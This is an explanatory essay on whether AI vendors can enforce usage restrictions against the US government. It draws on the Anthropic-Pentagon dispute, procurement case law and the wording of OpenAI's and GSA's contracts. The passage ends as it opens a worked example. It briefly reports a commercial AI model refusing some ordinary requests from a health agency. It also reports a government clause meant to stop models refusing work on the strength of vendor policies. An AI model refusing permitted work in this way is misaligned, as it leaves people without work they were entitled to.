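# Enforcing an AI vendor's safety terms against a government customer, and who should check compliance

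## Background: how governments buy AI and why usage terms came into dispute

AI companies sell their models to governments under contracts that often forbid particular uses, such as mass surveillance of citizens or weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Until early 2026, whether a company could enforce such terms against a government was a question for specialists. Then the US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and self-styled the Department of War since September 2025) had a dispute over two of these terms with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Emails, contract papers and sworn statements became public as a result, and much of the evidence on the subject comes from that dispute.

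In January 2026, Claude was running on classified Pentagon networks under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company could not see into those networks to read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. These facts come from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only through a leak, a news report or a contractor, if at all.

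### What a usage restriction is

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids the customer from using a product for a stated purpose. A vendor's usage policy is its published set of these restrictions. Anthropic describes the uses it rules out as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Its policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

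The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply to the Pentagon whatever it has signed, while a contract term binds only the parties to it, as Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. A usage restriction therefore matters mainly for conduct the law permits, because where the law already forbids something, the restriction at most adds the vendor as another party that can complain. Anthropic made this kind of argument about surveillance when it told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

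A technical safeguard is software that runs alongside a model and monitors its inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much more limited safeguard. It records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it keeps running its own controls, which it calls a "safety stack", on its Pentagon deployment.

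Developers train AI models to refuse some requests. Every copy of a model keeps that behavior, without any link back to the developer and regardless of what a contract allows, so refusals can block a customer's legitimate requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model fit the agency's mission. A model could also fail to refuse a prohibited use. Mass surveillance depends on scale, but a model that handles one request at a time may have no information about whether the message it is summarizing is one of ten or one of ten million.

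### Three ways a model reaches an agency

In an ordinary procurement, the agency signs directly with the vendor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main rulebook for buying goods and services. The rulebook supplies standard clauses and a dispute process, and it leaves the government with powers no private customer has, including ending the contract for its own convenience and ordering changes to the work. A usage restriction in such a contract is a promise from the agency to the vendor. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause for its own contracts that would stop an AI system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

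An other transaction agreement is also a direct deal between the Pentagon and the vendor, often for a prototype, but it sits outside those rules. The two sides write their own terms on disputes, termination and remedies, and few default terms apply where they write nothing. The Pentagon used this form for Anthropic's 2025 agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, from that agreement and three related ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief officials on where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. A vendor doing this work knows a lot about its customer's plans but does not necessarily know how the customer has used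 the model.

The last route runs through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the government. Claude reached classified networks this way, inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that the military uses to analyze intelligence. This route involves one contract between the Pentagon and Palantir and another between Palantir and Anthropic, but none between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Judge Lin, it was the Pentagon's "platform partners" that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, likewise referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Unless Palantir obtained a matching promise from the Pentagon, the Pentagon may never have promised anyone anything about how it would use Claude through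 Maven. The two contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir obtained such a promise.

A company can sell to the government through more than one route at a time. Anthropic had its own prototype agreement, and its model was also part of Palantir's product. Referring to "the contract" between Anthropic and the Pentagon obscures that there were two routes. The same restriction on the same model might bind the government under one route and only a contractor under the other.

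### The dispute, July 2025 to November 2026

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which limited what the Pentagon could spend but did not guarantee any spending. Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have regarded Anthropic's restrictions as a danger at that point. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, after vetting it for 18 months.

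The dispute began in the autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, which it believed Claude could not yet carry out reliably, or mass surveillance of Americans, where it feared among other things that Claude would collect more about people than the user intended. According to The Intercept, the break came during talks on extending the 2025 agreement to classified networks. The two accounts are consistent, because the Pentagon planned GenAI.mil for all levels of classification.

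Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the negotiating position a rule on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it.

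Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making a model do what people intend). He wanted troops to have new models within 30 days of public release, and he wanted systems built so that one supplier's component could replace another's at commercial speed. A vendor that can be replaced this way has less leverage over usage terms.

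A memorandum of this kind instructs the Pentagon's own officials. The clause binds a vendor only if the vendor signs it, so the January text could not by itself remove a restriction from an agreement already in force. It did remove the officials' freedom to compromise. The Pentagon wanted this because Congress and the courts set the limits on military action and the president and the secretary are accountable for it, while a supplier does neither. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

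Accounts differ on how much control Anthropic had asked for. Michael said the company's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

From late February events moved quickly.

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or else invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.
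- 26 February: Amodei refused in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, and by 2 March, after a public backlash, its chief executive Sam Altman had posted amendments on surveillance.
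- 3 to 5 March: Hegseth signed the formal determination, Anthropic received notice of it, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products. On 4 March, with the determination already signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes and challenges to them go to different places, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* sets out. The early rulings split. Judge Lin sided with Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the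 case, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
- May: The Pentagon announced agreements to run AI on its secret and more highly restricted networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose letters of 6 July MeriTalk describes, complained that Congress had learned almost nothing of the terms except that they permit all "lawful operational use".
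- 27 August: Judge Lin ruled that the designation and the wider bans were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, denied it due process and went beyond the statute the Pentagon had invoked in her court.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation under the other statute by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.
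- Early October: The Pentagon stopped using Claude. The six months had run out in late August, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a migration still under way on 11 September. The BBC's report that it was over reached print in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not disrupted operations, a claim that Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, notes is that of a military contractor.
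- 13 October: Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, a request that Constantin (2026) covers in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, on the strength of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

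### What "enforce" can mean

In both lawsuits, Anthropic challenged the penalty for refusing to give up its usage restrictions. It did not ask a judge to hold the Pentagon to a restriction or claim that the Pentagon had breached one. Nine months of litigation have therefore produced a good deal of law on what the government may do to a vendor who insists on such terms, but almost none on whether the terms work. Part of the difficulty is that people use "enforce" to mean at least five different things.

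One question is whether the term binds the government at all. That depends partly on who signed the contract containing it, and in the Maven arrangement, two private companies may have been the only signatories to Anthropic's policy. It also depends on what else the government has signed, since an "any lawful use" clause and a flat prohibition cannot both prevail.

Even if a usage term is binding, someone has to decide what it covers, such as how many people must be watched before surveillance is "mass", or whether a drone is autonomous if it picks its target from a list a human approved. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that didn't depend on existing law or Pentagon policy, while OpenAI accepted limits that refer to both. In Tillipman's reading, OpenAI's arrangement lets the government interpret the limits.

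A vendor also needs to be able to detect a breach. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. He did not know, according to The Intercept. Such a use would not necessarily have broken either of Anthropic's restrictions, but a company that cannot tell whether its model had a role in a strike also cannot tell whether a human made the decision. OpenAI claims to be better placed because its model runs only in the cloud and cleared staff stay involved, and it says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. Its contract amendment of 27 February has a section entitled "System Oversight", but the government redacted the whole section before releasing it. OpenAI may be able to see how its model is used on the government's network, which Anthropic could not,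 but its terms are less firm than Anthropic's and it has left much of the wording to the government.

Even when a vendor detects a breach, the usual remedies come late. In an ordinary procurement, the contractor generally has to keep performing and claim money afterwards. Ending the contract takes the tool away but doesn't undo what the agency has already done with it.

Finally, the vendor has to be able to afford the remedy. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Competitors were ready to replace it, one of them the same day, and Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Anthropic incurred those losses by declining to sign a clause. A vendor that went further and accused the Pentagon of breaking an agreed term would have little reason to expect better treatment.

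## When a usage restriction binds a government customer

A private company's terms can bind the US government if they are part of a contract that an authorized official has signed. When the Army buys a license to run a program on 20 computers, it agrees not to run it on a 21st, even though no statute forbids that. An agency can likewise promise not to use a vendor's AI for mass surveillance, while keeping whatever surveillance powers the law gives it and the freedom to use them with other tools.

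President Trump's order of 27 February accused Anthropic of forcing the Pentagon to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The quotation appears in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four technology trade groups on Anthropic's side. The Pentagon argues that accountable officials, not suppliers, should make military decisions. That is a good reason for an agency to refuse a usage restriction, but it doesn't void one the agency has signed, because accountable officials agreed to it.

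Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026) that the question isn't new, and points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". How much they can restrict it depends on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate.

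### The vendor's license is the usual starting point

Federal agencies usually buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under the policy in section 12.212, an agency accepts the license the vendor customarily gives the public, provided it is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. Tillipman notes that an AI company's customary terms include its usage policy. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return.

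The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, so section numbers in older decisions may not match the current text. The policy seems to still apply, since Tillipman described it as current law in 2026.

Some other purchasing routes favor the vendor's terms even more. Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot, and changing the AI terms would require reopening the whole agreement. Agencies also order from the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. If GSA accepted a vendor's usage policy in the master agreement, an agency placing an order generally cannot override it. A full negotiation under FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most room to write its own terms, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it when buying AI.

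The policy in section 12.212 has two exceptions, and the one for federal law mostly concerns money. A commercial license may require the customer to indemnify the vendor, meaning to cover its losses if someone sues. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and an open-ended indemnity does that. In *CiyaSoft Corporation*, a 2018 decision of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, Administrative Judge McNulty observed that the FAR's provisions on click-through licenses disallowed only indemnities of this kind. A usage restriction commits no public money, so it does not raise this problem.

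The exception for the government's needs matters more here. An agency can decide that a license banning some lawful use doesn't meet its needs, and Hegseth in effect made that decision for the whole Pentagon in his January memorandum. To act on such a decision under the FAR provisions that McNulty cited, contracting officers had to spell out in the contract any rights the agency needed beyond the standard minimum, or any lesser rights it would accept. An agency that takes delivery without doing so is in a weak position to object later.

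Only the contracting officer, the official empowered to sign for the agency, has the authority to accept a term. The law firm Wiley, in *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses*, warns vendors not to rely on licenses that users accept by clicking, because those users are almost never contracting officers. The same reasoning probably limits changes to a usage policy after signing. AI companies post these policies on their websites and revise them. If a vendor adds a prohibition halfway through a contract, nobody with authority has agreed to it, even if an analyst clicks "accept" on the new version.

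### CiyaSoft: terms the contracting officer never saw

The CiyaSoft case tested how little agreement is enough to bind the government to a software license's terms. In July 2010 a captain in an Army brigade in Afghanistan emailed CiyaSoft, whose software translated between English and Dari. The brigade had only 112 of the 340 interpreters it had requested. In August the Army bought 20 "single user" licenses for $96,800. The contracting officer had about six months' experience and had never bought software. He and the company did not discuss license terms, and the contract contained none beyond the words "single user".

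CiyaSoft normally enforced its one-computer limit through online activation. Its server recorded each computer and refused to activate the same copy on another. The company dropped online activation for the Army on its own initiative, because the Army's secure computers did not connect to the internet. It instead added a license term requiring the Army to send it a list of activations. CiyaSoft put the full license in the box of discs, a short version inside each disc's wrapping, and a notice in the installation window that users had to accept. The contracting officer saw none of these. The captain due to receive the box testified that he would probably have counted the discs but would not have looked for a license.

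Within days, CiyaSoft's server recorded one copy registered on two computers. The company later found copies on sale in Kabul and in Mashhad, Iran. The contracting officer did not answer its emails, partly because he had finished his tour and left the country. CiyaSoft eventually claimed $17.9 million, and the Army replied that it could not have breached a license that was never part of the contract.

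The Board disagreed. It reasoned that the Army had bought "licenses", so some license had to exist, and the Army could not point to any other. A contracting officer who buys licenses has a duty to ask what is in them, and the Board treated this officer as knowing what he would have learned by asking. It also relied on the government's policy of accepting customary commercial licenses and on the many court decisions enforcing shrink-wrap and click-through terms between private parties. It held that a commercial license can bind the government even if the government has "neither negotiated nor seen" it before delivery, provided the terms match those the vendor customarily gives other buyers and do not violate federal law.

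This is consistent with Wiley's warning about users who click, because the terms applied through the contract for licenses that the contracting officer had signed. Without that signature, the soldier's click would have had little effect.

CiyaSoft won on only two points, that the Army had installed one copy on two computers and that it had failed to supply the list of activations. The rest of the claim failed, mostly for lack of proof. CiyaSoft had multiplied the price of a license by an estimated 3,700 illicit copies but had no evidence for the estimate. It could not show what the Army had done with the discs after delivery, and it conceded that someone might have stolen the software. In 2022 the two sides were still arguing over damages (ASBCA, *CiyaSoft Corporation*, 2022).

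For an AI company, the decision is encouraging but has several limits.

The terms must be close to those the vendor gives its other customers. The Board excused the new activation list because it replaced a check that CiyaSoft ran on its other customers. Anthropic's Pentagon policy was looser than its commercial one, which should make it harder for the government to object. But a vendor with special government terms would be unwise to rely on a rule about customary terms.

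The product also has to count as commercial. The FAR definition allows minor modifications for government customers, and the Board counted removing online activation as one. Claude Gov is a harder case because a lawyer for the government could argue that a model adapted for classified intelligence work is no longer the product the public buys.

The Board did not infer limits on who could use the software where the license was silent. CiyaSoft complained that people outside the brigade had used it, but the license named the "US Government" as the customer. The Board took that to include any government employee, and any contractor acting for the government, on up to 20 computers. To confine the software to one brigade, CiyaSoft needed to say so in the license. An AI vendor that wants to stop one agency from passing its model to another likewise needs to put that restriction in writing.

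Finally, the Board found that every software license carries an unwritten duty not to reduce the software's value to its owner unnecessarily. For a single-user license, this includes taking reasonable care against copying. The Board drew on an 1876 Supreme Court ruling about a lease. Because the duty protects the vendor's property, it would not obviously cover mass surveillance, which harms the people under surveillance but doesn't reduce the software's value. A usage restriction has to be in the written terms, and even then the vendor must show that the breach caused it some damage.

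### Other transaction agreements

The FAR doesn't govern other transaction agreements, so its policy of accepting the vendor's customary license doesn't apply to them. Tillipman observes that an agency can use this freedom to secure broad rights, and a contractor can use it to add restrictions.

The difference matters when the signed text omits the vendor's usage policy. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the vendor can cite section 12.212 and CiyaSoft to argue that its standard terms came with the product. Under an other transaction agreement, it would have to rely on general contract law, including the private click-through cases that the Board cited. That argument might succeed, but it is weaker, so a sensible vendor would put every restriction in the signed text.

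A contract term can bind even if it only repeats existing law. OpenAI's published limits on surveillance refer largely to existing law, and Tillipman reads them as giving the company no separate right to prohibit a lawful use. They could still give OpenAI a remedy. The company generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the same conduct broke a promise to OpenAI.

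### When the developer has no contract with the agency

A developer whose model reaches the government inside an integrator's product has a more basic problem, because a contract normally gives rights only to its parties. If the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in a way Anthropic's policy forbade, Anthropic would still have to show that the Pentagon had made a promise to Anthropic.

Most contractors bring claims against agencies under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers procurement contracts. In the case that reached the Federal Circuit as *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024), Avue, a software developer, brought a claim against the Department of Health and Human Services and GSA. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction, holding that a software license alone is not a procurement contract.

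On 6 March 2024 the Federal Circuit, which reviews the contract appeals boards, set that dismissal aside. According to Wiley's *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers* (2024), the court found that Avue's allegation of a procurement contract was non-frivolous, which was enough for the board to hear the case. The court did not find that Avue actually had such a contract.

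Avue therefore lets a developer get a hearing but does not give it a right to enforce its license. A developer in Anthropic's position would still have to show that the government agreed to its terms. Its best evidence would be an integrator's contract that includes the developer's usage policy and is signed by a contracting officer. A contract that only mentions third-party licenses might also help, since CiyaSoft shows that a reference can be enough to incorporate a whole document. Such evidence would establish that the Pentagon was bound by the terms, though perhaps only to Palantir.

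Otherwise the developer has to work through the integrator. Its contract can require Palantir to obtain matching promises from the Pentagon and to act if the Pentagon breaks them. But Palantir would have to confront its customer on behalf of a supplier it can replace, which few companies would do willingly. A developer that cares about a restriction should therefore ask to see the wording of the government contract before it hands over the model.

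### Refusing restrictions in advance

The government can avoid a dispute over a vendor's terms after signing by excluding those terms beforehand. GSA spent most of 2026 writing an AI clause to do this.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and was as broad as the Pentagon's position. It gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and the system could not refuse work on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms from the contractor or from a "Service Provider", which GSA defined as a company that supplies the AI but "is not a party to the contract". The contractor was responsible for the service provider's compliance. A developer that supplied its AI through an integrator would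 thus have taken on duties to the government through the chain of contracts, but its own restrictions would not have bound the government.

Even this draft allowed some limits on use. It did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so refusals built in by training could have remained. It also let an agency and a contractor revise the license paragraph for a particular order, so a vendor could have kept a usage restriction by persuading the ordering agency to accept it.

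GSA (2026) published a revised draft for comment in June. By then it had narrowed the license for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license in its August comments (PSC, 2026) but still objected to duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may have no dealings with the company that sells it to the government.

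GSA issued the clause at the end of September, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It used a class deviation, a change to its own buying rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. The effective date was 19 October, but contracting officers could use the clause as soon as it was issued and could change existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add it to the schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA has promised a public comment period before issuing any such regulation.

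The final clause still prevails over conflicting terms of service, click-through licenses and other commercial agreements, but it is now less clear which terms conflict with it. In March almost any usage restriction would have contradicted the license for any lawful purpose. Will mentions neither that license nor the ban on refusals among the final provisions, which deal mainly with government data, accuracy and subcontractors. If both are gone, a ban on mass surveillance could be compatible with the clause, and the vendor's usage policy would still apply in civilian contracts where GSA or the agency has accepted it.

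GSA kept other forms of leverage. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. It may also suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. The contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints.

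This is how a buyer ordinarily rejects terms it dislikes. It publishes its own, and a vendor that cannot accept them does not sell to it. TechNet and the other trade groups based their brief on that point, arguing that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial contract terms into a finding that the supplier was a security risk. An agency that only declines a license loses access to one product, and the vendor can still sell to everyone else.

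## Who decides what a restriction forbids

A vendor and a government customer can still disagree about what a usage restriction covers after they sign the contract, and much then depends on its wording. The contract might flatly prohibit using the model for mass surveillance of Americans, even where that surveillance is legal, or it might permit every lawful purpose and refer to the laws that already limit surveillance. The two versions may give the same results for years, but they differ when the Pentagon concludes that a project is lawful and the vendor regards it as mass surveillance. The Pentagon's conclusion is irrelevant under the flat prohibition, but it decides the matter under the other version unless the vendor can show that the Pentagon has the law wrong.

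### Anthropic's exceptions and the Pentagon's objection

Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions. It eventually accepted all lawful uses with "two critical exceptions", according to Judge Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example of mass domestic surveillance but does not define the term. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Amodei wanted the exception because he thought some of this surveillance was legal.

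OpenAI had earlier taken a similar position. In June 2025, it announced that every use under its new Pentagon agreement had to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). Eight months later, it accepted the wording "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon had a serious reason to want that change. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. An officer can ask a government lawyer what the Fourth Amendment allows, but may have to ask the company what it meant by "mass." Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. The government's lawyer went further at a July hearing, arguing that it was not for company executives to question how the military used their technology, according to Parloff's live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of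 War* (2026).

The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that courts often don't get to test the government's reading of surveillance law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, gives an example from the years after the September 11 attacks, when Bush administration lawyers concluded that the president could authorize bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, and Congress eventually ended it. If a vendor had signed an "all lawful purposes" contract at the time, the government would have read it as covering the program.

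A qualifier can also let the government decide what a prohibition forbids. Michael offered Anthropic a clause in which the Pentagon would keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate". According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a loophole because the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate. A company spokesperson, probably referring to such phrases, told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's offer contained "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

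### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of the contract, with two sentences added on 2 March. The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols.

Tillipman objects that this leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The qualifiers do little to change that. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) note in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that "applicable law" repeats "lawful", that the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and that it could probably write the protocols too. OpenAI replies that the contract is only one layer of protection, alongside technical controls that the company runs itself.

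The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No statute specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, so the restriction depends on policy, mainly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", which the government has called a flexible term. The Pentagon therefore writes the rule, interprets it and can change it. The contract's limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where law, regulation or policy already requires a human to approve them.

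Tillipman objects that references of this kind depend for their force on authorities the government controls. OpenAI answers by pointing to a technical limit. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot flies a drone. OpenAI's claim may still be true of a weapon that has to keep working when it loses its connection.

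The February text's surveillance terms require intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other named authorities. They also rule out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". "Unconstrained" suggests that monitoring under some constraint is acceptable. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that "private information" was also a problem because it did not cover personal data bought from brokers. The text also bars use for domestic law enforcement, except where allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws.

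Tillipman makes the same objection, that the limits refer to laws the Pentagon itself interprets. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. But the two sides may mean different things by the phrase. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases in bulk, which it says it doesn't do, and uses other terms for gathering the data. Both parties could therefore sincerely agree that mass surveillance is illegal and still disagree about whether a particular project counts as mass surveillance.

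Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon then agreed on further language but had not formally signed it by 3 March. The new language provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

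Tillipman objects to two parts of the wording. "Consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the prohibition or limit it, and given the rest of the agreement, she thinks it refers back to laws that the Pentagon interprets. The word "intentionally" narrows the prohibition further. If an analyst is looking for a foreign agent and the model produces profiles of Americans along the way, the Pentagon can call the profiles incidental. The published text neither defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products nor sets procedures for handling them, and Tillipman suggests adding one or the other.

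OpenAI says the additions make explicit that the Pentagon will not use its tools for domestic surveillance, but its summary leaves out the word "intentionally". The addition on purchased data is still a real gain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address weapons. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the language would go beyond current law if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith.

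### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes to those laws would not loosen its limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. If a court agreed, the Pentagon could relax Directive 3000.09 next year and still have to meet the old standard whenever it used OpenAI's models.

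In Washington Technology, Tillipman accepted that the full contract might fix the law as it stood at signing, but found limited support for this in the published text. Only the directive has a date, 25 January 2023. The "1978" in the reference to FISA is part of the act's name. A drafter would normally fix the law by referring to it "as in effect on" a particular date, and the excerpt has no such wording. When asked about "applicable law", OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed to the contract's "date stamps", but there is no date attached to "applicable law".

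Howard and Versweyveld go further and argue that the government probably could not freeze the law by contract even if it tried. They rely on *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which concerned savings institutions that had taken over failing competitors after regulators promised them favorable accounting rules. Congress then abolished the rules. The institutions' contracts required them to follow "applicable" law, and Howard and Versweyveld read the Supreme Court's decision as taking this to include later laws.

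Winstar supports their reading of "applicable law" better than it supports the broader claim. The Court held the government liable for breaking its promise, even though Congress was free to change the rules. A promise to follow the 2023 directive when using OpenAI's models would not stop Congress or the Pentagon from adopting new rules for everything else. And if a law allowed more autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still legally keep a narrower promise to one supplier.

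Their point about the text is harder to answer. The sentence citing Directive 3000.09 describes the testing that the directive requires, but they argue that it does not promise OpenAI that the testing will be done. Even if it did, holding the Pentagon to the 2023 directive would not achieve much, because the directive lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

### An example: location data on a million Americans

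Suppose the Pentagon lawfully buys phone location records covering a million Americans. An analyst at a military command asks a model to combine them with other purchased data and list everyone who visited certain mosques and later traveled to New York.

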